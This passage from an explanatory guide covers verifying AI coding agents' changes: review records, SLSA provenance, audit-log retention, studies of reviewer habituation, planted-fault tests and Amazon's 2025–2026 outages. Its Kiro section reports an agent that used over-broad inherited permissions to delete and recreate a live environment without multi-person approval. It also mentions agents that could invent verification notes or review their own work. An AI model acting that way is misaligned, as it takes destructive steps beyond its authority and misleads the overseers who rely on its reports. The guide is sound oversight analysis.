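Dan can write the record as the text of his approving review. GitHub automatically adds the account, decision, commit and time, so he only has to fill in the criteria, evidence and exceptions. The text stays editable after he submits it, so the team should have a program copy each record to separate storage when the change merges. The Linux kernel's Reviewed-by tag serves a similar purpose with one standard statement, which takes less effort but records less detail.

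Farrag and Saber mention the objection to such records that reading a diff leaves no natural trace, and a compulsory trace may show only that somebody complied with the rule. This objection applies to a tick-box reading "I have reviewed this code", but less to Dan's note about the 0.1-second limit, which would be hard to write without having tried it. But an agent could invent such a note, so the verifier should write the evidence and exceptions personally and link to results that CI produced.

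Reserving the form for high-tier changes also helps. With 20 high-tier changes a week and two verifiers for each, the team fills in 40 forms. At three minutes each, that takes the team two hours a week, compared with the 40 hours it spends reading those changes. For a medium-tier change, a sentence about what the verifier checked is enough. When the AI reviewer approves a low-tier change, a program can log the model, the version of its instructions and its reasons.

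### What signed provenance adds

Dan's record covers the source code, but the shop's customers use a program that a build system made from that code. Somebody could alter the program before it reaches them, by accident or on purpose. Build provenance is a statement of which commit the build system used and how it built the program. The build system signs the statement digitally, and the signature no longer matches if anybody changes the statement.

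The best-known standard for this is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which is meant to let people assume that the analysis and review of the source code still apply to the finished program. Before a release, the shop's deployment script could check that the signature is valid and that the program was built from commit 7c41e09, the one in Dan's record. If an agent had built it from a later commit that nobody had approved, the script would stop the release.

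A separate part of the standard covers the source code itself. SLSA's *Source* sets four levels:

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | The code is in a version control system |
| 2 | The platform keeps a continuous history and issues a tamper-resistant statement about who made each change and when |
| 3 | The platform enforces the organisation's own rules and records that they were in force |
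| 4 | Two trusted persons agree to every change to a protected branch |

SLSA level 4 requires two trusted persons to agree to the final version of a change. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised, so an approval from Copilot or Cursor can't count as one of the two.

The two people can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. If a coding agent uploads the change under its own name, then on a strict reading the change needs two human reviewers, because the agent is not a trusted person. An organisation can make a permanent exception for a "trusted robot", but SLSA defines this as automation whose identity and code no single person can influence. This definition fits a program that updates libraries according to fixed rules better than an agent that acts on Dan's prompts.

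Level 3 would fill a gap in the payments team's record. If Hugo turned off the code-owner rule for an afternoon, changes could merge without Chloe's approval, but her approvals from that week would look the same as any others. Under SLSA, the organisation can no longer claim continuous enforcement once the rule lapses, and has to restart that claim from a new version.

None of this shows that the code is good. An older version of the SLSA site lists code quality and developers' intentions among the things the standard does not cover. Farrag and Saber add that signing standards can establish that a step ran and which identity ran it, but not that a person reviewed the change. Level 4 does require two people to agree, but each can agree with a quick click. The original double-refund fix could have met every level with a valid signature and still refused customers who returned two items.

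### How long the records last

| Record | What it can show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Commits, pull requests and merges | What changed, and when | No stated expiry |
| Submitted reviews | Who approved or commented, on which version | Nobody can delete them |
| GitHub's audit log | Who changed settings or permissions | 180 days |
| Git events in the audit log, such as pushes | Who moved code in or out | 7 days |
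| A CI run that is waiting for approval | That an agent's change was ready for testing | 30 days |
| Cursor's identity tokens | Which agent run made a request | 5 minutes |

The pull request is the safest place for the verification record because it stays with the code. It also holds the findings, fixes and approvals together, so Anthropic treats it as the audit record.

The pull request doesn't show which settings were in force, and the audit log keeps that information for only 180 days. If an auditor asks in September about a refund change from January, the team can show that Chloe approved it, but can no longer show from GitHub's log whether anybody had switched off the code-owner rule that week. GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization* also warns that exports of Git events leave out merges made in a web browser, so the exported log alone may not show how a change arrived.

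GitHub's page gives a limit of "up to seven months" for some events, but one way of querying the log returns only 90 to 120 days. A team should plan for the shortest limit that applies to it. Large companies can stream the log continuously to their own storage. GitHub's *What are audit logs?* also describes a setting for how long a company's own installation keeps the log. A smaller team can export the events about protected branches and permissions once a month. GitHub limits each export to 100 MB or ten minutes of processing, but one month of settings changes for a team of eight should fit easily.

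The payments team should keep its records for as long as the code is in use, and for as long afterwards as a customer, auditor or court could ask about it. It should store them where neither the team nor its agents can edit them. Storage space is no reason to delete any records, since 200 changes a week produce 10,400 records a year, or about 104 MB at 10 kilobytes each.

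## Testing whether the checks are real

The payments team can now show who approved each refund change and what that person says they checked. It still doesn't know how many faults its verifiers miss. After months of changes with no faults, Chloe could be reading much less closely than she did at the start, even if she completes every verification record honestly.

### How a check becomes a formality

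Suppose Chloe has checked 40 refund changes from one agent and found nothing worth refusing. The next arrives late on a Thursday, along with six others. Its description is clear, CI has passed and the AI reviewer has found no faults. Chloe also knows that Dan will read the change, because it is in the high tier. She has several reasons to hurry, and none of them comes from reading the code. Dan opens the change an hour later with the same reasons to hurry, and he also sees that Chloe has approved it.

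In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) built a theory of this process from practitioners' writing. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, took a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026, and used AI models to label the relevant passages. They then developed the theory from those labels, largely by hand. It has 26 factors and 67 links between them. According to the theory, a heavier workload makes reviewers read less deeply and less willing to do the job well. Clean, idiomatic code has a similar effect. One practitioner wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Reviewers who skim also learn less about the codebase, which makes them worse at the next review. Suspicion of AI code and refusing to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse have the opposite effect.

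Agarwal, Miller and colleagues propose these links for others to test. Some of the articles came from companies that sell review tools, and some may have been written by AI. The theory is therefore a good list of things to look for, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

Other studies give partial support. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, a 2026 study of pull request descriptions, found an association between how agents describe their changes and how reviewers respond, though clear descriptions may accompany simpler changes or better code. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Respondents who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported more subtle bugs, with a correlation of 0.66 (1 would be a perfect correlation). These are self-reports, and people who use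 AI constantly may both accept more code this way and report more bugs.

An AI reviewer gives people one more thing to trust or check. Respondents to the survey by Dorner and colleagues wrote of having to "review the AI review". Farrag and Saber note that Romanchuk and Bondar, who described the responsibility vacuum, use the term "ritual review" for approvals that no longer depend on what the reviewer understands.

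### What repositories show

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests to projects with at least 100 stars, taken from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had only automated review, so a person visibly took part in reviewing about 16%.

Human-written changes provide a necessary comparison, because many of them get little review too. For projects that had both kinds, the figures were much closer:

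| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| A person visibly took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Only people took part, as a share of reviewed changes | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that gave an agent instructions | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part about equally often, but a quarter of their comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an agent. Some of those commenters were probably acting as submitters. The counts have errors in both directions. Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had read and silently approved it, and they counted a comment saying only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review. They also didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

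The share of changes that nobody reviews may have fallen since. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues counted only merged pull requests, in a different collection. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written ones had no human review. By early 2026 the share was approaching 14%, about the same as for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of the agent-written changes, the only person who had examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. If the developer counts as the submitter, as in the payments team's table, agents' work gets less independent review.

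In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 conversations attached to specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. This could mean that reviewers scrutinised the AI-written code more closely, that it needed more correction, or that agents misunderstood what reviewers wanted. Some of the extra rounds were the agents' own replies. The figure is based on 6,519 conversations, 2.3% of the total. It excludes changes that nobody commented on, so it is compatible with Duma and colleagues' finding that many changes get no review.

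In the same data, AI reviewers started 928 conversations about agent-written code. In 94% of them, the agent was commenting on its own work. A team that counts pull requests "with review" should not count these conversations as review.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in AIDev. They divided each person's reviews into tenths in chronological order. Across 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The agent-written changes did not get smaller over that time. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient with everybody.

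Yu and colleagues think reviewers were getting used to agents' code and inspecting it less. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would also raise approvals and reduce comments, and the agents were updated during 2025. Without a measure of code quality, the study can't distinguish justified trust from carelessness. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same rise in approvals, but it uses the same dataset, AIDev, so it isn't independent confirmation.

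Yu's results and those of Agarwal, Miller and colleagues could both be right, although they seem to conflict. A project can start reviewing more of its agents' changes while its regular reviewers read each one less closely. A team that measured only how many changes had a human review would then see an improvement.

### Whether accountability makes people check better

Naming a verifier should help if people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. The closest experiments come from aviation, where researchers studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. Because of this bias, a pilot may miss a problem when the aid gives no warning, or follow the aid when other instruments show it is wrong. The equivalent errors in code review would be missing a fault that the AI reviewer didn't report and accepting a correction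 that makes the code worse.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios in which these errors were possible, and made some of them accountable for their performance. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect, but in an analysis made afterwards, whether they had come to feel accountable did matter. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes a similar pattern among students and commercial pilots in simulated flights. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors.

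Feeling accountable may not cause people to check more, since conscientious people probably feel more accountable and also check more. But given the experiments, the team shouldn't expect much from a name in a table. If the feeling does matter, the team should ask Chloe how she used the AI reviewer's findings, because the students and pilots who did better felt accountable for how they used the automation.

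People can be held accountable for how they reach a decision (process accountability) or for how it turns out (outcome accountability), a distinction the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock drew in 1999. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, reviews experiments that favour process accountability and points out blind spots in that research. Across three studies, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that people who answered for their process made better judgements on relatively simple tasks, but not on complex ones. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* found that forecasters who answered for both process and outcome were more accurate than those who answered for process alone.

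None of these studies involved code. If their results carry over, asking verifiers to explain their method would help most with simple checks, such as whether somebody rehearsed a rollback, and less with judging whether a refund function suits the way customers behave. The verification record covers the process, but verifiers should also hear about the outcome, including faults found later in changes they approved.

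In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), people programmed with an AI assistant, either alone or with a human partner. With a partner, they felt more responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions and submitted less AI-generated code. Several said the other person's presence made them more careful. But the experiment was about learning to program together, and submitting less AI-generated code doesn't show that they found more faults.

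In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers treat code differently when they think an AI wrote it. They tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed parts of it to an AI. Participants looked at code labelled as AI-written for longer, up to 60% longer for one complex passage, and many said they had read it more thoroughly. But their eyes moved across it in steps of about the same length, which suggests they did not scan it in finer detail. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not measure how many of the faults participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

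A label can also change which code people choose. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between pairs of fixes for real security flaws. AI models had written every fix, but after each choice the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted that the label was why. The experiment tested prejudice about authorship, and participants were not held accountable for bad choices.

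Interviews suggest that accountability at least changes what people do. One practitioner in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described reading results "line by line" because "I'm accountable for it", and said the work had become harder. The team has to allow hours for this extra effort. Both Rahman and colleagues and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) point out that earlier studies reveal little about how individual reviewers judge AI-written changes, so a team has to measure its own verifiers.

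### What the usual measures miss

Time to approval is easy to collect, but it includes time spent waiting as well as reading. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours while comments fell. A manager who saw only the times might have concluded that reviewers were taking more care. Very short times are more informative. If somebody approves a 900-line change one minute after it opens, the team should ask that person how they checked it.

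A fall in the refusal rate could reflect better code or weaker checking. In the same study, requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%. Yu and colleagues suggest auditing long runs of approvals by one reviewer. Chloe's run of 40 would be weak evidence of poor checking on its own. If one refund change in 20 deserved refusal, a perfect verifier would still have a 13% chance of approving 40 in a row (0.95⁴⁰), but only a 1% chance of approving 90. Setting a target for refusals would make the refusal rate useless as a measure, because verifiers could meet the target by objecting to variable names.

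Comments that led to changes are better evidence that somebody engaged with the code. Zhong and colleagues counted a conversation only if a later change addressed a comment and remained after the merge. They also found that projects adopted 56.5% of the code changes suggested by human reviewers but only 16.6% of those suggested by AI reviewers. Both measures give a renamed variable the same weight as a prevented double refund. They may also become less useful as agents handle more of the replies, since an agent will often make whatever change a reviewer asks for, sensible or not. The team can partly correct for this by sorting a sample of the comments by the harm they prevented.

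Escaped defects are the closest of these measures to what customers experience, but they arrive late and depend on somebody noticing. They also have to be compared with the number of changes. When the payments team went from 64 changes a week to 200, its escaped defects might have doubled from two a month to four. The rate per change would have fallen by about a third, but customers would have met twice as many faults. The team needs the rate to judge its checks and the total to judge whether it is releasing too much.

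A second reviewer can find faults before customers do. This reviewer should check a random sample of changes without seeing the first reviewer's comments or decisions. Two reviewers can still miss the same fault, or disagree about code that has none, as when METR's maintainers rejected patches that their own projects had already merged. The team should therefore agree beforehand to count failed acceptance criteria and harm to customers as faults, but not style issues.

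### Planting faults safely

With all of these measures, nobody knows how many faults there were to find. A team can plant faults so that it has a known number to measure against. Amina could take ten old high-tier changes, put one fault in each, mix them with ten unaltered changes and ask the verifiers to check all 20 in the usual way.

The exercise belongs in a separate copy of the codebase, with made-up customer data and no credentials that could release code to the live shop. If Amina put the faults in the real queue and a verifier missed one, it could reach customers before she stopped it. The verifiers should know that exercises take place and that the results will be used to fix the process, not to rank them. They will probably read more carefully than usual, so the exercise is likely to overstate how many faults they normally catch.

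The score depends largely on which faults are planted. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments in which AI reviewers looked for single bugs planted in short functions. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, in every run. When the bugs broke insurance, tax or aviation conventions that the code didn't mention, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the bug and the model. A payments team that planted only textbook bugs would learn little about its AI reviewer. The two-returns fault and other faults from the team's own history that the verifiers haven't seen are much better choices.

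Some of the planted changes should have features that make people hurry. One could come with a confident description and a passing test that repeats the code's mistake, and another with the AI reviewer's approval. If verifiers find the fault in a change without these features but miss a similar fault in a change that has them, they are relying on the description, test or approval.

Ten faults are enough to reveal a serious problem. If the team decides in advance that finding fewer than eight is a failure, verifiers who normally catch 90% of such faults will fail about 7% of the time, and verifiers who catch only half will pass about 5% of the time. The exercise can't distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 90%, so a drop from nine faults found to eight doesn't show that the verifiers have got worse.

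Hugo can use the same copy to test the platform's settings. He can open a refund change there, have only the AI reviewer approve it, and see whether it merges.

### What 60 clean changes prove

The payments team merges 120 low-risk changes a week and has people read 12 of them, chosen at random. After five weeks they have read 60 of 600, which took about 20 hours, and found no faults. The other 540 could still contain faults.

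If a fraction *r* of changes were faulty and readers noticed every fault, the chance of finding none in 60 would be (1 − *r*)⁶⁰. The usual 95% limit is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *r*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The result is therefore compatible with a fault rate of 4.9%, or about 29 of the 600 changes. An exact calculation for a group of only 600 gives 27. Dividing three by the number of changes read gives a quick approximation, here 5%.

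The readers won't notice every fault. If they catch a fraction *c* of the faults, each change they read reveals a fault with probability *c* × *r*, so the limit on *r* must be divided by *c*. If they catch half, the limit rises to 9.7%, or about 58 changes. Planting low-risk faults can give an estimate of *c*, but only a rough one if the exercise is small. The table shows the limits for three possible results.

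| Changes read | Faults found | Highest likely fault rate if readers catch every fault | If they catch half | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% | 9.7% | 5 |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% | 15.3% | 5 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 25 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. One fault in 60 gives an estimated rate of about 1.7%, or ten faulty changes in 600. But to show that the rate is probably below 1%, the team would need to go about 25 weeks without finding a fault, and twice that if its readers catch only half the faults. In that time the agent, the AI reviewer or the codebase will probably change, so the early results will no longer apply to the current setup. Reading 24 changes a week would halve the time but take four more hours a week.

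The calculation requires a random sample. If readers pick changes that look interesting, or if submitters know which ones people will read, the limits don't apply. Anthropic weights its samples of automatic approvals towards riskier code. This is better for finding serious faults, but a team that does it has to correct for the weighting before estimating an overall rate.

A 4.9% limit may be good enough for the low tier, but at 20 high-tier changes a week it would allow about one faulty change every week.

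### What to do about a bad result

The right response depends on why the check failed. Adding verifiers won't help if the tiers are wrong, nor will raising the tier if nobody has time to read the work. The team should set its limits before it sees the results. The numbers below are a reasonable start for the payments team, and other teams should adjust them based on how much harm their faults could do.

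| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers find fewer than eight of ten planted high-tier faults, but find most of the rest when they get more time | They are hurrying | Slow the intake |
| They still miss the faults with more time | They don't know that part of the system well enough | Train them or name other verifiers |
| They find the faults, but the queue grows for three weeks in a row | There are too few verifiers | Add verifiers, and slow the intake until they are ready |
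| A re-reader finds one change to refunds or card data in the low tier | A sorting rule is wrong | Raise the tier of that type of change the same day and re-read the earlier ones |
| Re-readers find two or more harmful faults in 60 low-risk changes | The low tier is too broad, or the automatic checks are too weak | Move the affected types of change to the medium tier |

Slowing the intake means limiting how many changes agents may open. If high-tier changes need 40 hours of verification a week and the verifiers can give only 30, the limit should be 15 of those changes a week instead of 20. Amina, who controls how many agents the team runs, has to impose it. Asking Chloe and Dan to be more careful would not give them the ten hours they lack.

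A single refund change in the low tier justifies a new rule, because the program will sort every similar change the same way. One misaligned button in 60 changes doesn't justify one, since even a good low tier will let a few such faults through. Two harmful faults in 60 could mean a rate as high as 10%, or 60 changes in 600, and waiting for a more precise estimate would mean merging another 120 low-tier changes every week, most of them unread.

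## Tracing a failure back to the check that missed it

The payments team uses samples and planted faults to estimate how many faults get past its checks. When a fault reaches customers, the team also has to find out which check should have stopped it and what to change. Many organisations respond by adding an approver. Amazon reportedly did so in March 2026 after a run of outages on its shopping site, but the company denies it.

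### Amazon's outages in March 2026

On 5 March, Amazon's website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or see prices. The company's retail engineers discussed recent outages at a weekly meeting the following Tuesday. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected a wide area. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper also reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the site's infrastructure, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

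In a correction published on 11 March, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. It also denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

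According to NDTV's summary of internal Amazon documents that Business Insider obtained, an outage on 2 March showed customers the wrong delivery times, causing about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* reports that an internal review identified Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, as a primary contributor. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the outage on 5 March, after somebody released a change to the live site without using the formal documentation and approval process.

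| Question | What journalists reported | What Amazon said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| How far was AI involved? | AI-assisted changes were a factor in a trend of incidents | One recent incident involved an AI tool |
| Did AI help cause the 2 March outage? | An internal review named Q as a primary contributor | In the one incident with an AI tool, the cause was "unrelated to AI" |
| Did AI-written code cause an outage? | The briefing note mentioned "AI-assisted" changes, a broader term | No |
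| Did AI-assisted changes need senior sign-off? | Yes, if a junior or mid-level engineer made them | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI |

Amazon's correction doesn't date the wiki incident, but it was probably the 2 March outage, in which Q reportedly played a part. If so, Amazon can be right about the code and the internal review right about Q, because an AI tool can give bad advice without writing any code. The claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is harder to accept, since the bad advice the engineer received came from an AI tool.

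Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, also relays the Financial Times's claim that a document prepared for the meeting originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The newspaper had seen two versions of the document. The deletion could have been an attempt to protect the company's AI programme or an ordinary correction of a draft.

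The dispute over sign-off may be partly about wording. The Financial Times wrote that engineers "require" it, while The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* wrote that they "now require" it. Amazon denied introducing a new requirement, which does not rule out an older or narrower one. But a spokesperson also denied that junior and mid-level engineers now need senior sign-off on every AI-assisted change, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The rule's existence is therefore still disputed, and other companies should not copy it as Amazon's policy.

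Several outlets also reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect shoppers. Engineers working on them reportedly had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". The reset is consistent with Amazon's denial of AI-specific rules, because it depended on which system a change affected, not on whether an AI helped write it. In that respect it resembles the payments team's tiers.

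The 90 days would have ended in June 2026, and Amazon does not appear to have published any results. In October, Terkowitz (2026) released a memo in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo urges all of the company's software engineers to use AI but favors judging them by long-term outcomes. According to the memo, using counts of code changes or AI use as targets could do harm. The memo covers how Amazon assesses its engineers, so it is not evidence that the reset reduced outages.

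### The Kiro incident

An earlier dispute concerned Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers their spending, failed in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February that the interruption lasted 13 hours. It wrote that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

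Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access permissions. It argued the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action, and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Afterwards it made peer review compulsory for access to live systems.

Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* explains how Kiro could bypass the usual requirement that more than one person approve significant changes. Kiro inherited the permissions of the engineer overseeing it, which were broader than intended, so it could delete the environment without that approval.

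The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. By then both sides agreed that there had been a second incident but disagreed about which part of the company it had affected.

Amazon's explanation of the December failure is a good argument for fixing the permissions, since Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower ones. But it does not show that the agent played no part, because an engineer with the same permissions might well have chosen a smaller repair. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions.

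### Five questions about an escaped defect

The payments team can trace an escaped defect by answering five questions in order:

1. Which change caused the harm?
2. Which gate should have caught it?
3. What evidence did the verifier have?
4. Did the verifier have the time to examine the change and the authority to refuse it?
5. Would another control have been better?

A failure can come from a change made well before the most recent one. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, describes a Microsoft outage in November 2026 caused by a bug in a fix the company had released in July. The bug locked up servers under a certain type of load, and the fix ran worldwide for over three months before causing trouble. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. A team that undid only its latest release would have left such a bug in place.

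Sometimes no recent change is to blame. In October 2025, AWS lost the internet address of its DynamoDB database service in one region, and the failure spread to other services. Hall (2026) explains in *AI code quality* that the cause was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of several processes acts first. The AWS account of the outage describes one program that plans the addresses and three independent copies of another that carry out the plans. Hall warns that people who blame every outage on AI will miss mechanisms like this one.

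To answer the third question fairly, the team has to look at what the verifier could see at the time. The fault in the double-refund fix looks obvious now that everybody knows one order can have two refunds. A verification record like Dan's protects against hindsight because it lists the evidence and exceptions as they stood on the day of approval.

The table applies the questions to Amazon's incidents, assuming that the incident with the wiki was the one on 2 March.

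| Question | 2 March | 5 March | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | An engineer acted on an AI tool's bad advice, by Amazon's account | Somebody released a change outside the approval process, according to reported documents | The agent deleted an environment, according to the Financial Times |
| Gate | Unknown | The approval process | Approval by more than one person |
| Evidence | Unknown | None, because the change skipped the gate | None, because the change skipped the gate |
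| Time and authority | Unknown | No verifier took part | No verifier took part |
| Better control | A limit on how far one error can spread, and perhaps a test of delivery times | A platform that refuses unapproved releases | Narrower permissions |

In two of the three incidents, apparently, nobody had a chance to refuse the change, so telling verifiers to be more careful would not have helped. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that Treadwell listed bypassed authorisation requirements among the causes of incidents since the third quarter of 2025.

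Only Amazon could fill in the unknown cells for 2 March. Its investigators would need to know whether anyone reviewed the engineer's work, whether that person could see that the advice came from an old wiki page, and how many other changes were waiting. Bansal (2026) quotes one Amazon developer who described managers' message as "speed is the number one priority". Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units faced more urgent incidents each day because of job cuts, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. These remarks are a reason to check a verifier's workload, but they do not establish what it was on 2 March.

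Complex systems usually fail only when several defences fail together, although the questions can seem to imply a single cause. The Kiro incident required an overly broad role, an agent that chose a drastic repair, and engineers who let it work alone. In a forum discussion of a DNS outage, the commenter tptacek recommends an essay by Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, that rejects the idea of a root cause. A team can accept Cook's point and still use the questions if it continues to the fifth after finding a cause, because the easiest cause to remove may not be the one that set off the failure.

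### What each remedy prevents

| Remedy | Fault it prevents | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A senior approver | A mistake that somebody with long experience of the system would recognise | Changes that skip review, and faults missed in a hurried one |
| Narrower permissions | Damage outside the task, such as deleting an environment | A wrong change to something the agent is allowed to edit |
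| A new test | The same fault coming back | Cases nobody has thought of |
| A higher tier | Too little checking of a dangerous type of change | Changes that skip the gates |
| A staged release | A fault reaching every customer before anybody notices | Faults that appear slowly or only under heavy load |

Senior sign-off needs no new software, but it can take up much of senior engineers' time. Suppose a team's junior and mid-level engineers submit 90 AI-assisted changes a week. Checking them at 20 minutes each takes 30 hours. Split between two senior engineers, that is 15 hours a week each, five times the median review time in the survey by Dorner and colleagues. If each senior engineer can spare only five hours, they have less than seven minutes per change.

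PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* objects that the reported rule would add work for a much smaller staff, because Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025. The extra review may also be less effective than it seems. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that the company's top security engineer considers human approval a broken safeguard because people do it inconsistently when they have to repeat it. A team gets more from its senior engineers by sending them only the few changes that depend on their knowledge. Ten such changes a week would take each of the two engineers 100 minutes.

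If the reported figures and Amazon's account are both right, a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes would also have missed most of the harm in March. The 5 March outage accounted for 98% of the orders lost in the two outages (6.3 million of 6.42 million), and the rule would not have applied to it if only the 2 March incident involved an AI tool. Even a rule covering every change would have failed on 5 March unless the platform enforced it, because somebody released the change without using the existing process.

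A staged release, which gives a new version to a small share of customers before everyone else, might have done more. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in six hours, or 17,500 a minute. If the change had reached 1% of customers and engineers had withdrawn it after ten minutes, Amazon would have lost about 1,750 orders. This assumes that losses were even over time and across customers, that engineers could have released this change in stages, and that the fault would have shown up at once. Ten minutes with 1% of customers would probably not have revealed the Microsoft bug, which needed a certain type of load. A load test could have reproduced that bug if somebody had known what load to try.

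A staged release does not protect the first customers to receive it. If the shop released a faulty refund function to 1% of customers, it would still send out money it might never recover. The payments team needs a test for any refund fault it already knows about, and can use staged releases to limit the damage from unknown ones.

Raising the tier is the right remedy when a change went through the correct gates but got too little attention. If Grace merges a one-line change to the checkout page that charges some customers twice, changes of that kind belong in the high tier. Raising the tier doesn't help when a change bypassed the gates. Each type of change added to the high tier also leaves Chloe and Dan with less time for the others.

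### When blame falls on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

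One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but the automation also contributed, because it had left them with little practice at flying this way and then returned control to them at the hardest moment.

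A senior engineer with seven minutes to check each change would be in much the same position. Their name would be on every approval, so they would be the obvious person to blame for the next outage, even though someone else had decided how many changes they had to check. Providers' terms similarly make the customer responsible for what the AI produces.

Amazon's "user error" explanations fit Elish's idea less well. Amazon did blame people and defend its AI tools, but whoever set up the role that Kiro used presumably had some control over its permissions, and an engineer who reads an AI tool's advice can often check the source of that advice. Amazon also publicly accepted that its systems had let one engineer's error do too much damage. Whether these people were crumple zones depends on what they could realistically have known and done, which Amazon has not made public.

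The opposite danger is that if people blame every failure on "the system", nobody has much reason to read the next change closely. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty, the problem of many hands, in which it is hard to hold any one person responsible for a decision that many people contributed to. Chloe and Dan face a small version of this problem whenever they both check a refund change.

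Both dangers become smaller if people answer for what they controlled, because each person then has a reason to be careful about something they can change. If Chloe had the time, evidence and authority to refuse a faulty refund change, she should have to explain why she approved it. If she had too little time, Amina should explain why there were so many agents. If a platform setting let the change skip Chloe altogether, Hugo should answer for that setting.

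### Blameless incident reviews

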